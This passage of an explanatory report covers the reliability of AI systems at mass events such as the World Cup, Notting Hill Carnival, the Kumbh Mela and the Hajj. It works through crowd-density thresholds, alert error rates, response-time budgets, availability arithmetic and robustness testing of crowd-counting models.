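# Reliability of AI Systems at Mass Public Events: Requirements, Testing Before Launch and Live Operation

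## What AI does at mass events and what reliable means there

Football tournaments, carnivals, concerts and pilgrimages draw far more people than a site or city handles on an ordinary day. Organisers and police now use artificial intelligence (AI) at many of these events to watch crowds through video cameras, look for wanted people, screen visitors for weapons, help referees and answer questions. The software has to work on a fixed date, often in conditions its developers never tested.

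Reliability, in this setting, is the probability that a system does its required job, under stated conditions, for the whole period in which people need it. This is close to the definition in an international standard that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites in its guidance on AI risk: an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. No engineer can promise that a machine will never fail, though the phrase "zero-fail", from Scripps News' *Andrew Giuliani-led task force readies for 'zero-fail' World Cup mission* (2026), may suit officials preparing for a tournament. Engineers can specify the job, period and conditions, and then estimate how often the system will fall short.

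### The main uses

Crowd monitoring probably has the most lives at stake. Software uses video to estimate how many people are in each part of a site and raises an alert when the density passes a set level. Eleven people died in a crush outside Bengaluru's M Chinnaswamy Stadium in 2025. For the next cricket season, the home team put software from the Indian firm Staqu on the stadium's 500 or more cameras, according to Business Today's *How Staqu’s ‘Jarvis’ is securing RCB’s home ground for crowd control*. The software also raises an alert when somebody enters a restricted area. Staqu's chief executive said that it flags a possible emergency only when a sudden rise in density coincides with running, so that a cheering crowd does not set it off. That should reduce false alarms, but people in a slow crush have no room to run, so detecting one depends on the separate density alert.

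Live facial recognition software converts each face that passes a camera into a set of numbers and compares it with a watchlist of people the police want to find. At London's Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, it led to 214 alerts and 121 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation*; the year before, it identified 98 people and led to 61 arrests.

Evolv's *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Each Day* describes how the company's scanners work at stadium gates. Visitors walk through, and a "red box" shows the guard whom to search and where. Evolv's *Great Events Are Remembered for the Experience, Not the Logistics* reports that the company screened more than 3.5 million fans during the 2026 World Cup, at six stadiums, several fan festivals and New York's Penn Station. It quotes satisfied fans but doesn't give the number of weapons found,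 weapons missed or false alarms, so it is evidence of how many people the scanners can process, not of how reliable they were.

Officiating systems measure where players and the ball are. At the World Cup, 16 tracking cameras in each stadium supplied the data for offside decisions, according to FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026). FIFA also had all 1,248 players scanned in 3D so that the software could use each player's real measurements, according to its *New innovations developed with Technology Partner Lenovo shine* (2026).

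AI assistants answer visitors' questions in ordinary language. Fast Company Middle East's *These AI bots want to help fans navigate World Cup host cities* reported that New York's tourism body had recorded over 45,000 conversations in 68 languages with its chatbot, Libby. Staff get AI assistants too. TechInformed reported that FIFA planned a command centre where AI would write daily summaries of operations, and all 48 teams used FIFA's match-analysis tool.

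The World Cup had all of these at once, across 104 matches in 16 cities. *AI to Power Every Layer of FIFA World Cup 2026* (Valverde, 2026) reports that FIFA also built digital models of the stadiums to predict congestion. The host stadiums had facial recognition cameras, according to CNA's *World Cup propels surveillance to new heights*, a commentary by an academic. According to one security vendor's estimate in WPTV's *'Every camera becomes an eye'*, several thousand cameras in Miami fed a single command centre. Sharing on that scale saves money and staff, but one broken network link can disable several systems together.

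### From one camera image to a steward at a gate

When a camera above a festival gate films the crowd getting denser, the footage is useful only if it leads someone to close the gate within a minute or so.

The camera has to be running and pointing at the right place. At the Maha Kumbh Mela, the Hindu festival in the Indian city of Prayagraj, some angles hid so much of people's bodies that the count had to rely on heads or torsos, a police officer said in The Star's *Using AI to stop festival stampedes* (2025). The control room cross-checked its totals against rail and bus data. Next, a network carries the image to a computer. If the picture freezes on the way, the failure is silent, because staff still see a plausible crowd and nothing warns them that the system isn't working.

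A model, which is software trained on many example images, then turns the picture into an estimate, say 4.6 people per square metre. The system compares that number with its alert threshold. If the threshold is 5, no alert appears, however good the estimate was. If the threshold is 4, an alert appears, and an operator has to notice it, look at the live picture and decide that it matters. The operator then radios the team at the gate. Somebody there has to hear the call, have the authority to shut the gate, and have enough colleagues to hold it shut.

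Several of these links failed in Puri, on India's east coast, where three people died in a crush at the Rath Yatra chariot festival on 29 June 2025. Only 123 to 232 of the 275 cameras delivered pictures, and many pointed the wrong way, according to the state inquiry's findings in IANS's *Puri Stampede Tragedy* (2025). The Wire gives only the lower figure and adds that the control room had no live view of key places. The density software did not perform as required. Congestion was still visible on the working feeds, but the officer overseeing the control room failed to alert anyone. The two most senior officers in charge of the crowd were absent. The inquiry traced the crush to a vehicle entering the packed ground, so it is unclear whether working cameras would have saved the three people. By the next festival the city had 473 AI cameras and two command centres, The Week (2026) reported. More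 cameras improve coverage, but they don't fix the density software or ensure that officers are present and raise the alarm.

At the Maha Kumbh, the weak point may have been the human response to AI alerts. After a crush there killed at least 30 people in January 2025, an anonymous official told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, that AI cameras had sent timely alerts "from every junction" but that too few police were on the ground to act on them. The official had an obvious interest in defending the technology, and Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) cites no alert log that would confirm the claim. Only about 250 of the festival's 2,750 cameras had AI analysis, according to The Tribune.

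At the Grand Mosque in Mecca, staff reportedly acted on what an AI system detected. During Ramadan in 2025, the system detected that the mosque was full, a Saudi transport official told AFP in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2025). In TRENDS MENA's version of the report, the official added that staff then stopped the flow of people towards the mosque. The Saudi platforms combine ordinary video with thermal imaging, according to Al Arabiya English's *How Saudi Arabia is using AI to transform the Hajj experience* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Expands Use of AI to Serve Hajj Pilgrims* describes a separate team in Mecca that monitored the systems themselves around the clock during the 2026 pilgrimage. Such monitoring is the obvious defence against failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The only account of how the Mecca systems performed is the operator's own.

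A system can perform poorly even when each of its parts is decent. The chain above has seven links: camera, network, model, threshold, operator, radio and the person at the gate. If each link works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 87% of the time (0.98⁷). Each link would also have to maintain that 98% during a surge, when bodies block the view, phones congest the network and stewards are already busy.

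### Words for failure

Availability is the share of the required time during which a system is working. An availability of 99% over a ten-hour day allows six minutes of outage, whether those minutes fall at noon or at the final whistle. A system that crashes often but restarts in seconds can have high availability and low reliability, because reliability requires running without interruption. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions differ from those in which developers built or tested it.

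Two kinds of error matter in systems that raise alerts: false alerts, which report something that has not happened, and misses, which are real events that trigger no alert. The invented counts below describe a crowd-monitoring system that makes 10,000 checks during one festival day.

| | Dangerous crowding | No dangerous crowding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,900 | 9,910 |
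| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 30 out of 90, or 33%. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real events that raise an alert, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Stewards therefore respond to two false alerts for every correct one, and the system misses a quarter of dangerous situations.

The same system is right in 9,930 of its 10,000 checks, an accuracy of 99.3%. A system that never raised an alert would score 99.6%. A single percentage, such as the 99% "detection accuracy" that Staqu claims for earlier large events, therefore means little until the company says what it counted.

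Police false alert rates can be misread in the same way. The Metropolitan Police put its rate at 0.0003% of more than three million faces scanned. A later statement from the force counts 12 false alerts in a year, again among more than three million faces. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the trial a failure. One false alert in 330,000 faces is also about 0.0003%, so the two forces had much the same false alert rate per face scanned. Precision at the stations was still zero, because the only alert was false.

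One alert is far too few to judge the software by, but the comparison does show how heavily precision depends on the number of wanted people who walk past. The detection rate remains unknown because nobody counts the people on the watchlist whom the cameras fail to recognise. The 121 arrests from 214 alerts at Notting Hill don't measure precision, because a correct alert can end in a conversation rather than an arrest, as it did for most of the 86 registered sex offenders whom officers stopped there.

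### How events differ from ordinary days

In Hindustan Times' *A fine balance*, former Indian police chief OP Singh calls a crowd "our most predictable disaster", because the authorities know the date, the place and the number of people a year ahead. He is rightly criticising poor preparation, but the fixed date also means that a host city cannot postpone a software launch by a month, as a bank can. The NYNJ Host Committee (2026) launched its AI concierge for World Cup visitors to New York and New Jersey on 10 June, the day before the tournament's opening match.

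AI systems for mass events can rarely be tested at full scale. The Maha Kumbh takes place every 12 years, and the officer running its control room in 2025 said that AI had never been used at so large a gathering and that the police would learn afterwards where it had been right and wrong. Engineers cannot simulate a million people pressing towards a river, but they can rehearse some parts, such as answering a million questions. *UC San Diego Helps Prepare AI Tourism Assistant for World Cup Crowds* (Bruch, 2026) describes how the San Diego Supercomputer Center helped the developers of Xoli, Mexico City's assistant for tourists, spread requests over four graphics processors before the World Cup and see how it coped with heavier traffic.

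Event crowds also look unlike the pictures used to train most models. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Nineteen people died in October 2026 near a pandal, a temporary festival structure, in Kolkata. Mint's *The Kolkata crush and mechanics of pandal safety* explains how crowd counting can fail in such a setting. Standard models detect heads and shoulders, whose outlines start to merge at around four or five people per square metre. Umbrellas, ponchos and reflections from wet ground make counting even harder. Mint offers this as a general account of the technology and gives no evidence that a miscount contributed to the deaths. If this account is right, the software undercounts as the crowd becomes more dangerous.

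Temporary structures can make a crowd density estimate wrong even when the headcount is perfect. The geographer Monika Vij told the Hindustan Times that what matters is the width left for walking once stalls and parked vehicles are in place. For example, if a lane of 100 square metres holds 200 people, software working from the empty street plan calculates a density of two people per square metre. If stalls occupy 60 of those square metres, the true density is five people per square metre.

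Dangerous cases are also rare. One researcher estimates that India has a crowd disaster almost once a month on average, but any single venue may go years without one while its cameras process an enormous number of harmless scenes. The system therefore has many chances to raise false alerts, and there are very few real events on which to measure its detection rate. Even the French trial of video analysis around the Paris 2024 Olympics gave results that the Sénat, France's upper house, judged too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or dropping the technique.

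Temporary cameras and stewards' handsets that rely on the public mobile network share its limited capacity with tens of thousands of phones. If congestion delays video by 40 seconds, the crowd will have moved by the time the footage arrives.

### Advice and immediate effect

Most of these systems advise staff, who check an alert before acting on it. A guard searches the visitor, an officer compares the face with the photograph, or an operator looks at the live picture before closing a gate. This check can stop a false alert from doing harm, but it doesn't help when the system misses something, because no alert prompts anyone to look.

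Offside calls are now closer to taking effect immediately. At the 2022 World Cup, the system sent its findings to the video assistant referee, who reviews incidents on a screen. In 2026, it sent clear offsides straight to the officials on the pitch so that an assistant could raise the flag at once. FIFA limited this to a player's position, which can be measured geometrically, and left people to judge whether a player who had not touched the ball was interfering with play. The assistant still raises the flag but has almost no time to question the measurement, so in practice the call is close to automatic. Wimbledon's electronic line calling, which failed during a match in 2025, has no line judges as backup.

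Visitor assistants also belong in this group, though they look harmless. If a chatbot names the wrong gate, the visitor heads there before any staff member has seen the answer. In the University of the Sunshine Coast's *AI at the World Cup*, human-factors researchers recommend that AI only support human decisions. That is workable for a search or an arrest, but staff cannot review every answer from an assistant like Libby, which had handled over 122,000 queries before the tournament began. Most of the checking therefore has to happen before an assistant answers visitors. Neurun, the company behind the New York and New Jersey concierge, does some of it by having other AI agents question its bots and grade the answers.

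## Turning the job into measurable requirements

A requirement is a statement about a system that a test can show to be true or false. "The software shall detect dangerous crowding" fails that standard, because two engineers could watch the same test and disagree about whether the software passed. To make it testable, somebody has to decide how dense a dangerous crowd is, how soon the alert must come, what light and weather the software must work in, and how many mistakes the staff can cope with.

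Those numbers should come from the harm the organiser wants to prevent. A buyer who starts from the supplier's brochure tends to require whatever the product already does. An invented example illustrates the steps. It is a six-hour concert with 60,000 people, four operators, and software that analyses images from 50 cameras. Any figure for the concert without a cited source is an assumption.

### Why "95% accurate" is not a requirement

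Suppose the software judges each camera's picture once every 30 seconds. Over six hours it makes 36,000 judgements across the 50 cameras, and at 95% accuracy 1,800 of them are wrong. A system with that accuracy could raise 300 false alerts an hour or, as in the earlier festival example, never raise an alert.

Whether 95% accuracy is enough also depends on the job. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, used video software that was about 95% accurate to study a crush during the 2006 Hajj pilgrimage. They averaged more than 30 million measurements, so individual errors had little effect on their results. An operator deciding whether to close a gate has only the latest few measurements, so each error matters more.

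A system can score well on some measures and still be too inaccurate on the one that matters. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.91 (a combination of precision and detection rate) and a median alert delay of 111 milliseconds for a crowd-monitoring system. But the F1 score is for detecting sudden departures from a zone's recent average. The system's mean error in density is 3.2 people per square metre, so a true density of five could easily appear as two or eight, and the system cannot enforce a limit of five.

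### From the harm to the thing the system must notice

Civil aviation has an established method for turning possible harms into measurable requirements. Engineers set an upper limit on how often a harmful event may happen, then divide that allowance among the parts that could cause it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this method to software that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. Detection starts at most 85 metres from the sign, so the software has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to give the warning.

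For the concert, the harm is that people cannot breathe. According to *Exploring the Consequences of Crowd Compression Through Physics-Based Simulation*, the crowd-safety engineer John Fruin concluded that virtually all crowd deaths come from compressive asphyxia, in which surrounding bodies squeeze the chest. Trampling, which press reports usually blame, also happens. In the 2006 videos, Helbing and colleagues saw people stumble and disappear underfoot, but only after the crowd had become so tight that it moved people against their will. Both harms therefore have the same early sign, a crowd packing together, which the system must detect.

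Density is the usual measure of packing, but it may not be the best one. Helbing and colleagues argue that density alone doesn't identify the critical time and place precisely. They multiply it by the variance of people's speeds, which rises when the crowd starts to lurch, and call the result "pressure". The 2006 accident began where and when this value peaked. Venue guidance still uses density, so the concert's requirements do too.

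### How dense is too dense

Published limits on crowd density depend on what the crowd is doing. *Static crowd density (general)*, by the crowd scientist G. Keith Still, gives an upper limit of five people per square metre for a standing audience. Walking people need more room, and Still's *Crowd density* says that adding people stops increasing the flow at two to three per square metre. *Crowd problems and crowd safety*, a chapter of Still's doctoral thesis, says that international guidance associates densities above four people per square metre with significant risk.

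Seoul's authorities have had to turn such figures into actions since October 2022, when a crush in an alley in the Itaewon nightlife district killed 159 people. Smart City Korea (2022) describes a manual from the city's Mapo district that sets a response for each level. *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster* (Liang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to estimate how dense the Itaewon crowd became.

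| People per m² | What happens or applies at this level | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Typical safety limit for events in UK guidance | Still |
| 2–3 | Mapo staff watch the cameras more closely | Smart City Korea |
| 4 | UK guidance figure for a moving queue | Still |
| 4–5 | Mapo mobilises its standby team and informs police and fire services | Smart City Korea |
| 4.7 | UK guidance figure for standing areas at sports grounds | Still |
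| above 6 | Local flow falls to a third or less, so people arrive faster than they leave | Helbing and colleagues |
| 6–7 | Mapo sends a public text message and dispatches police and firefighters | Smart City Korea |
| about 7 | The crowd behaves almost like a fluid, and shock waves can throw people three metres | Fruin, quoted by Helbing and colleagues |
| 7.6 (peak 9.95) | Simulated average density in the Itaewon crush | Liang and colleagues |

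For Halloween 2026, Seoul set 361 cameras in 14 districts to alert the city, police and fire command centres automatically at five to six people per square metre, according to The Korea Times' *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Never again* (2026) describes this as the highest alert level. That is late, because five is already Still's upper limit for a standing crowd, and the flow collapses just above six. In a 2023 drill, the city had used a trigger of three people per square metre, according to South China Morning Post's *Seoul tests crowd safety plan ahead of Halloween crush anniversary*. Seoul also put 3,271 staff on the streets in 2026, so the automatic alert was far from its only protection. An organiser with fewer staff would need an earlier alert.

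A density limit must also specify the area over which the software averages. Helbing and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the densest spots reach twice the average. If a camera reports three people per square metre across a large zone, the density may be six somewhere in the picture. The concert's limit therefore applies to every patch of ten square metres.

No threshold is exact. Helbing and colleagues had to scale their densities by 0.7 to match an older curve, and they attributed the mismatch to differences in body size between countries. Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi (2025), in *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, point out that most dense crowds cause no accident and that the triggers of many accidents remain unclear. The concert's organisers choose four as the alert level and six as the level that the crowd must not reach, so that they have time to respond.

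### Working backwards to a time limit

The time available to respond depends on how much faster people enter an area than leave it. If four more people enter a ten-square-metre area each minute than leave it, the density rises by 0.4 people per square metre per minute and goes from four to six people per square metre in five minutes. Every step from detecting the crowding to relieving it has to fit into those five minutes.

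| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Software raises the alert | 30 s |
| An operator gets to the alert and checks it | 60 s |
| A steward hears the radio call and closes the way in | 60 s |
| People already past the barrier arrive and the crowd begins to loosen | 120 s |
| Margin | 30 s |

Only the top row is a requirement on the AI system, and it accounts for a tenth of the total. Cutting the software's delay from 30 seconds to 111 milliseconds would save less time than posting a steward at the barrier beforehand. Roy Choudhury and colleagues say that their system redirected 14 guards at the Kumbh Mela within 2.1 minutes of an alert, compared with an average of 7.8 minutes under manual coordination at earlier festivals. (Their summary gives an average saving of 34%, so 2.1 minutes is probably faster than typical.) If the concert's stewards took 7.8 minutes, the whole sequence would last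 almost 12 minutes. The alert would then have to come at about 1.3 people per square metre, which is below the level that UK guidance regards as safe for an entire event, so it would hardly ever stop.

Crowds have become dangerous at very different speeds. Liang and colleagues found that in Itaewon, the first caller warned police of a possible crush at 18:34, and the first report of the accident came at 22:15. That left more than three and a half hours to act. The first rescue team arrived 13 minutes after the report, so a system that detects only the crush itself does little to help people who cannot breathe.

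In the 2006 Hajj crush, stop-and-go waves appeared at about 11:53. At 12:19 the crowd began to lurch in all directions, and the accident followed about ten minutes later. Helbing and colleagues describe the lurching as practically impossible to control, even with large numbers of security staff. The stop-and-go waves are therefore the useful warning to design for, because they appeared more than 30 minutes before the accident.

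At the other extreme, Roy Choudhury and colleagues report a jump to 8.3 people per square metre within 90 seconds at a victory parade in Bengaluru. If 16 extra people a minute press into the concert's ten-square-metre patch, density rises from four to six people per square metre in 75 seconds, before a steward has heard the radio. No advisory alert can meet that deadline. Barriers and limits on numbers have to prevent such a surge, and the requirement should explicitly exclude it from what the software covers. Paek Seung-joo, a disaster-protection specialist, made a similar point to the South China Morning Post about Seoul's cameras, calling prevention the fundamental solution.

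A detection rate without a deadline can therefore mislead. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (2026) tested congestion warnings on drone video of six scenes, two of which contained danger. In one, the software flagged every dangerous frame, a detection rate of 100%, but with a precision of only 23%. Its warnings came an average of 4.4 seconds ahead, too late for a steward who needs a minute. It missed the danger in the other scene completely. The clips had just 300 frames, around ten seconds at ordinary video speeds, which left little room for longer warnings.

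### Writing down the operating conditions

All these limits apply only under stated conditions. For the concert, the organisers might require the software to work from daylight to a darkened stage, through haze and moving coloured lights, in steady rain, at densities from zero to eight people per square metre, and while 60,000 phones share the mobile network. The range of densities must extend well past the alert level, because otherwise a supplier could pass the test with sparse crowds, which are easy to count.

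The requirements should also cover small physical details. Roy Choudhury and colleagues report that overhead decorations at the Bengaluru parade cut person detection by about 14% in two zones. According to Still, a crowd looks denser from a low camera, which can mislead the operator who checks an alert. Software that reports people per square metre needs a measurement of how much ground each pixel covers, and someone has to repeat it if a rigger moves a camera.

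Requirements for rain are harder to set. Mint cites unnamed research in which head-detection accuracy in crowd counting dropped by more than 65% in wet weather. Without a known source, the figure can't be the basis for a requirement, but it is a good reason to demand a test in the rain.

Pai lists the assumptions behind the aircraft calculation, including a firmly mounted camera and uncorrupted data. Each assumption is a requirement that someone else must meet, which for the concert means the rigging crew and the network provider. Organisers can also change the conditions to suit the software, for example by banning umbrellas or lighting the exits. When conditions go outside the limits, the system should warn staff to stop relying on it.

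### Limits for misses and false alerts

The organisers expect 20 real density episodes during the evening. With a detection rate of 90%, the software misses two of them on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a missed episode causes harm. Suppose stewards notice four out of five missed episodes themselves, and one in a hundred of the rest injures somebody. The expected number of harmful episodes is then 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.004 per concert, or one in every 250 concerts.

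If the organisers will accept only one in 1,000, they can either raise the detection rate to 97.5% or leave the software as it is and post enough stewards to notice 19 out of 20 episodes it misses. The one-in-a-hundred figure is the least certain number in the calculation, because researchers don't know what turns a dense crowd into a fatal one. The multiplication is also valid only if stewards and software fail independently, and darkness may well cause both to miss an episode. One evening with 20 episodes is also not enough to prove a rate of 97.5%.

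The limit for an episode then has to become a limit for the model. Pai allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxiing operations. The software gets 12 images of each sign and has to recognise it in only six, so the model may miss it in as many as 10% of single images. The concert's software could similarly make six density estimates in its 30 seconds and raise an alert if at least four are above the limit. The episode's detection rate would then reach 90% even if each estimate caught the crowding only 80% of the time. Both calculations depend on errors being independent from one image to the next. If an umbrella hides the same heads in all six images, the detection rate stays at 80%.

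The operators' time limits how many false alerts the software can raise. A check takes 30 seconds, and each operator can spend a quarter of the shift checking alerts. Four operators therefore have 3,600 seconds an hour for checks, enough for 120 alerts, or 2.4 per camera. Over six hours, they can check 720 alerts. If the software raises that many and detects 18 of the 20 real episodes, its precision is 18 out of 720, or 2.5%, and the operators check 39 false alerts for every correct one.

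That is probably too many. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for chemical plants and similar sites, recommends about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes and rates more than two as poor. The concert's budget is five in the same period. The guide assumes that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the effect, and it tells other industries to adapt its figures. Glancing at a video picture is much quicker, but a real episode takes more than a glance to handle. If each of the 18 correct alerts occupies an operator for ten minutes, they use up half the time available, and the budget for false alerts falls to 360, or 60 an hour.

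If a requirement allows many alarms, operators may stop checking them. Before explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people in 1998, operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry.

An hourly average can also hide a flood of alerts. If 240 alerts arrive in the half-hour when the audience leaves, checking them takes all four operators the full half-hour. The IChemE guide counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and the concert's organizers could set ten in ten minutes as the limit for each operator.

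### Availability, spares and recovery

An availability requirement has to refer to the hours of the event, because a figure such as 99.9% means little without a period. Over six hours, 99.9% allows 21.6 seconds of outage. Over a year it allows 8.8 hours, so a supplier's system could be down for an entire six-hour concert and still meet an annual contract.

Even then, an average over many events can hide a long failure. If a crashed server takes five minutes to restart, one crash every 14 concerts still keeps average availability at 99.9%. On the night of the crash, availability is 98.6%, and five minutes is also how long the crowd takes to go from four to six people per square metre. Recovery time therefore needs its own limit. The time budget above has a margin of 30 seconds, so the system should recover within 30 seconds or tell staff at once that they must watch the crowd themselves.

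The target also has to cover the whole chain. If the cameras are available 99.9% of the time, the network 99.5% and the analysis server 99.9%, the chain's availability is 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 = 0.993. That means 151 seconds of outage in six hours, seven times the allowance, even though two of the three parts meet the target.

The obvious remedy is a second network link. If the two links fail independently, both are down only 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time. The chain's availability rises to 99.8% and the expected outage falls to 44 seconds. To reach 21.6 seconds, the organisers would also have to improve the cameras and the server.

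The spare link helps much less if both links share a power supply, because a power failure then takes out both. If power failures account for four-fifths of each link's downtime, the expected outage is 129 seconds, hardly better than with one link. If they account for all of it, the spare does not reduce the outage at all. Sharing a switch or a congested mobile network limits the benefit in the same way.

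In April 2025, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal during the Madrid Open tennis tournament. ATP Tour's *Play cancelled for the day in Madrid due to power outage* (2025) reports that the tournament lost its electronic line calling and that a camera on cables was stranded over the main court. A second line-calling computer on the same mains supply would have failed too.

A backup system is better if it works differently from the original, because a duplicate would probably miss the same problems. Seoul's Yongsan district, which includes Itaewon, has 218 AI cameras and also receives warnings from a separate national crowd-alert system, according to Segye Ilbo's *핼러윈 안전관리 총력…용산구, AI CCTV 218대 가동*. When the national system sends a warning, staff check the location on the cameras, which can catch crowding that the cameras' own software has missed.

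With 50 cameras, "available" needs a definition too. If each camera independently works 99.9% of the time, all 50 work at the same time only about 95% of the time, so at least one is out for about 18 minutes of the concert. Losing a camera over the front of the stage matters much more than losing one over an empty car park, so the organisers should name the few cameras that must not fail and back up each with a second camera covering the same area.

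### An advisory alert and an automatic line call

At the concert, 20 false alerts for each correct one are acceptable because operators check them. In a tennis match without line judges, nobody checks the system's line calls. At the same precision, 20 out of every 21 "out" calls would be wrong, which would make the match unplayable.

The time limit is also shorter here, about a second instead of minutes. Oceania Football Confederation's *Testing times for goal-line technology* lists four requirements that football's rule-making body, the International Football Association Board, set for systems that detect whether the ball has crossed the goal line. The system must confirm a goal automatically within one second, which anyone can test with a clock. FIFA explains that this speed lets the referee respond immediately without stopping play. The signal goes only to the match officials, on their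 watches. The system must also "be accurate", which, as worded, has the same defect as the supplier's 95%.

Automatic line calling needs an error limit for the hard calls. If a tennis match has 800 bounces to judge and only 40 land close to a line, a system could get half the close ones wrong and still be 97.5% accurate. A usable requirement would state the largest permitted error in millimetres and a separate error rate for close balls. Wrong "in" and "out" calls matter about equally here, whereas at the concert a miss is far worse than a false alert.

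The two systems should also handle faults differently. An umpire can stop play, as officials did in Madrid, so line-calling software that detects a fault in itself should withhold the call and alert the umpire immediately. Nobody can pause a crowd, so if the concert loses ten of its 50 cameras, the crowd-monitoring software should keep analysing the other 40 and show the operators which areas it no longer covers.

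## Laboratory tests under difficult conditions

Organisers can't reproduce the full range of light, weather and crowd density at the venue before the concert, but engineers can simulate much of it on a computer. They take pictures for which they know the correct count, degrade them in controlled steps and measure how much less accurate the software's counts become. Assistants that answer visitors' questions also need laboratory tests, which use questions instead of pictures.

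### Building a test set that matches the event

A test set is a collection of inputs with known correct answers. For crowd counting, people mark every visible head in each picture, and engineers compare the software's count with the human count. The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the two counts, whether the software counted too many people or too few.

The best test pictures come from the same cameras at an earlier event. For a new site, such footage is difficult to get in advance, according to *L2HCount* (2025), a paper on counting dense crowds. The next best choice is footage of a similar event, filmed from a similar height and angle. Public collections are easier to find but match less well. Hasan and Peng (2026) used four of them in *CrowdCC*, with 2,432 test pictures showing from 0 to 9,059 people. Many are photographs from the web, so a good score on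 them is weak evidence that a system will work well with a camera on a lighting tower.

The mixture of pictures also matters, because 600 frames picked at random from an earlier evening would mostly show a half-empty field. The concert's organisers could instead define four density bands (up to two, four, six and eight people per square metre) and three kinds of light, then collect 50 pictures for each of the 12 combinations. The top band is the hardest to fill, because few events get that dense and nobody can safely pack volunteers together to film them. *L2HCount* addresses the shortage by simulating dense crowds. Simulated pictures can reveal a gross undercount, but heads in a real crush may overlap in ways the simulation doesn't reproduce.

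Engineers also have to keep the test pictures out of the training data. Two video frames taken a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the score partly measures what the system has memorized. Engineers can avoid this by using footage from different cameras and different days for training and testing.

### Degrading the pictures in steps

Hasan and Peng applied 23 kinds of degradation, at three severities each, to 26 crowd-counting models. These are some of their settings:

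| Condition | Light | Moderate | High | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Exposure compared with the original |
| Camera shake | 5% | 15% | 25% | Length of the blur compared with the distance between heads |
| Poor focus in the distance | 5% | 10% | 15% | Size of the blur compared with the distance between heads |
| Sensor noise | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.050 | Standard deviation of the noise |
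| Video compression | 30 | 35 | 40 | Setting of the H.264 video format; higher means a coarser picture |
| Rain | 300 | 600 | 900 | Density of rain streaks |
| Poles, railings and banners | 6% | 15% | 28% | Share of the picture they cover |

They scaled blur to the distance between heads because a blur of five pixels barely alters a face near the camera but can erase a head at the back of the field. For rain and snow, they measured contrast, brightness and colour in real bad-weather photographs and kept the simulated pictures within the usual range. They did not test whether software that works in simulated rain also works in real rain.

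Some degradations change the correct answer. When a simulated banner hides a sixth of the heads, Hasan and Peng remove those heads from the answer key, so that the software isn't marked down for missing them. But the hidden people are still pressing on their neighbours, so the concert's organisers should score these pictures twice, once against the visible heads to measure the software's performance and once against all heads to check whether the camera is in the right place.

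A graph of error against severity shows the limit of the operating conditions, which is the severity at which error reaches the maximum the organisers can accept. Poor focus in the distance raised the average error by 18% at the light setting and by 182% at the high one. If the concert's organisers can accept 50% more error than on clean pictures, they can use a slightly soft lens but not a badly focused one. Cast shadows added only 11.5% on average across the three severities, so they need much less testing time.

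A model's error on clean pictures is a poor guide to its error on degraded ones. In three of the four collections, the model with the lowest error on clean pictures did not have the lowest error on degraded ones. On one collection of street scenes, for example, the best model on clean pictures had an average error of 6.3 people, and another model had 6.5. On degraded pictures, their errors rose to 14.0 and 12.1 respectively.

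Engineers should also test the exact version of the model that will run at the event. Small computers next to cameras often use a compressed model that stores its numbers with eight bits. In 104 comparisons, this compression made models less sensitive to bad pictures 60 times and more sensitive 44 times, so engineers cannot assume that it will help or hurt. On the clean pictures in one collection, compression raised one very small model's error from 76 to 91 people.

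Hasan and Peng degraded each picture in only one way. A concert combines darkness, haze and heavy compression, which together could do more damage than their separate effects added up. With 23 conditions, there are 253 possible pairs, so engineers would have to choose the few combinations that the event is most likely to produce.

### Why averages can hide dangerous failures

Suppose 90 of 100 test pictures show ten people on the concert's ten-square-metre patch, and the software is wrong by one person each time. The other ten pictures show 50 people, and the software counts 35. The mean absolute error is only 2.4 people, but in the dense pictures the software reports 3.5 people per square metre instead of five, which is below the alert level of four.

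Real models also miss more people in dense scenes. When Hasan and Peng sorted their pictures by crowd size, degradation added 4.9 people to the average error in the sparsest quarter and 32.1 in the densest. As a share of the crowd, however, the added error was larger in the sparsest quarter, at 8.7 percentage points, than in the densest, at 4.3. A supplier who quotes only percentages can therefore make dense scenes look easier than sparse ones. In the four models that mark individual heads, degradation mostly caused missed heads and few false detections, which lowers the count.

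The worst run needs its own limit, separate from the limit on the average, because some systems give different results on the same pictures. The results of software that adjusts itself while running may depend on the order in which frames arrive or on a random starting point. Engineers can average five runs in the laboratory, but each camera gets only one run at the concert, and a good average does not protect the people below the camera if that run goes badly.

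### A drone study with 525 runs

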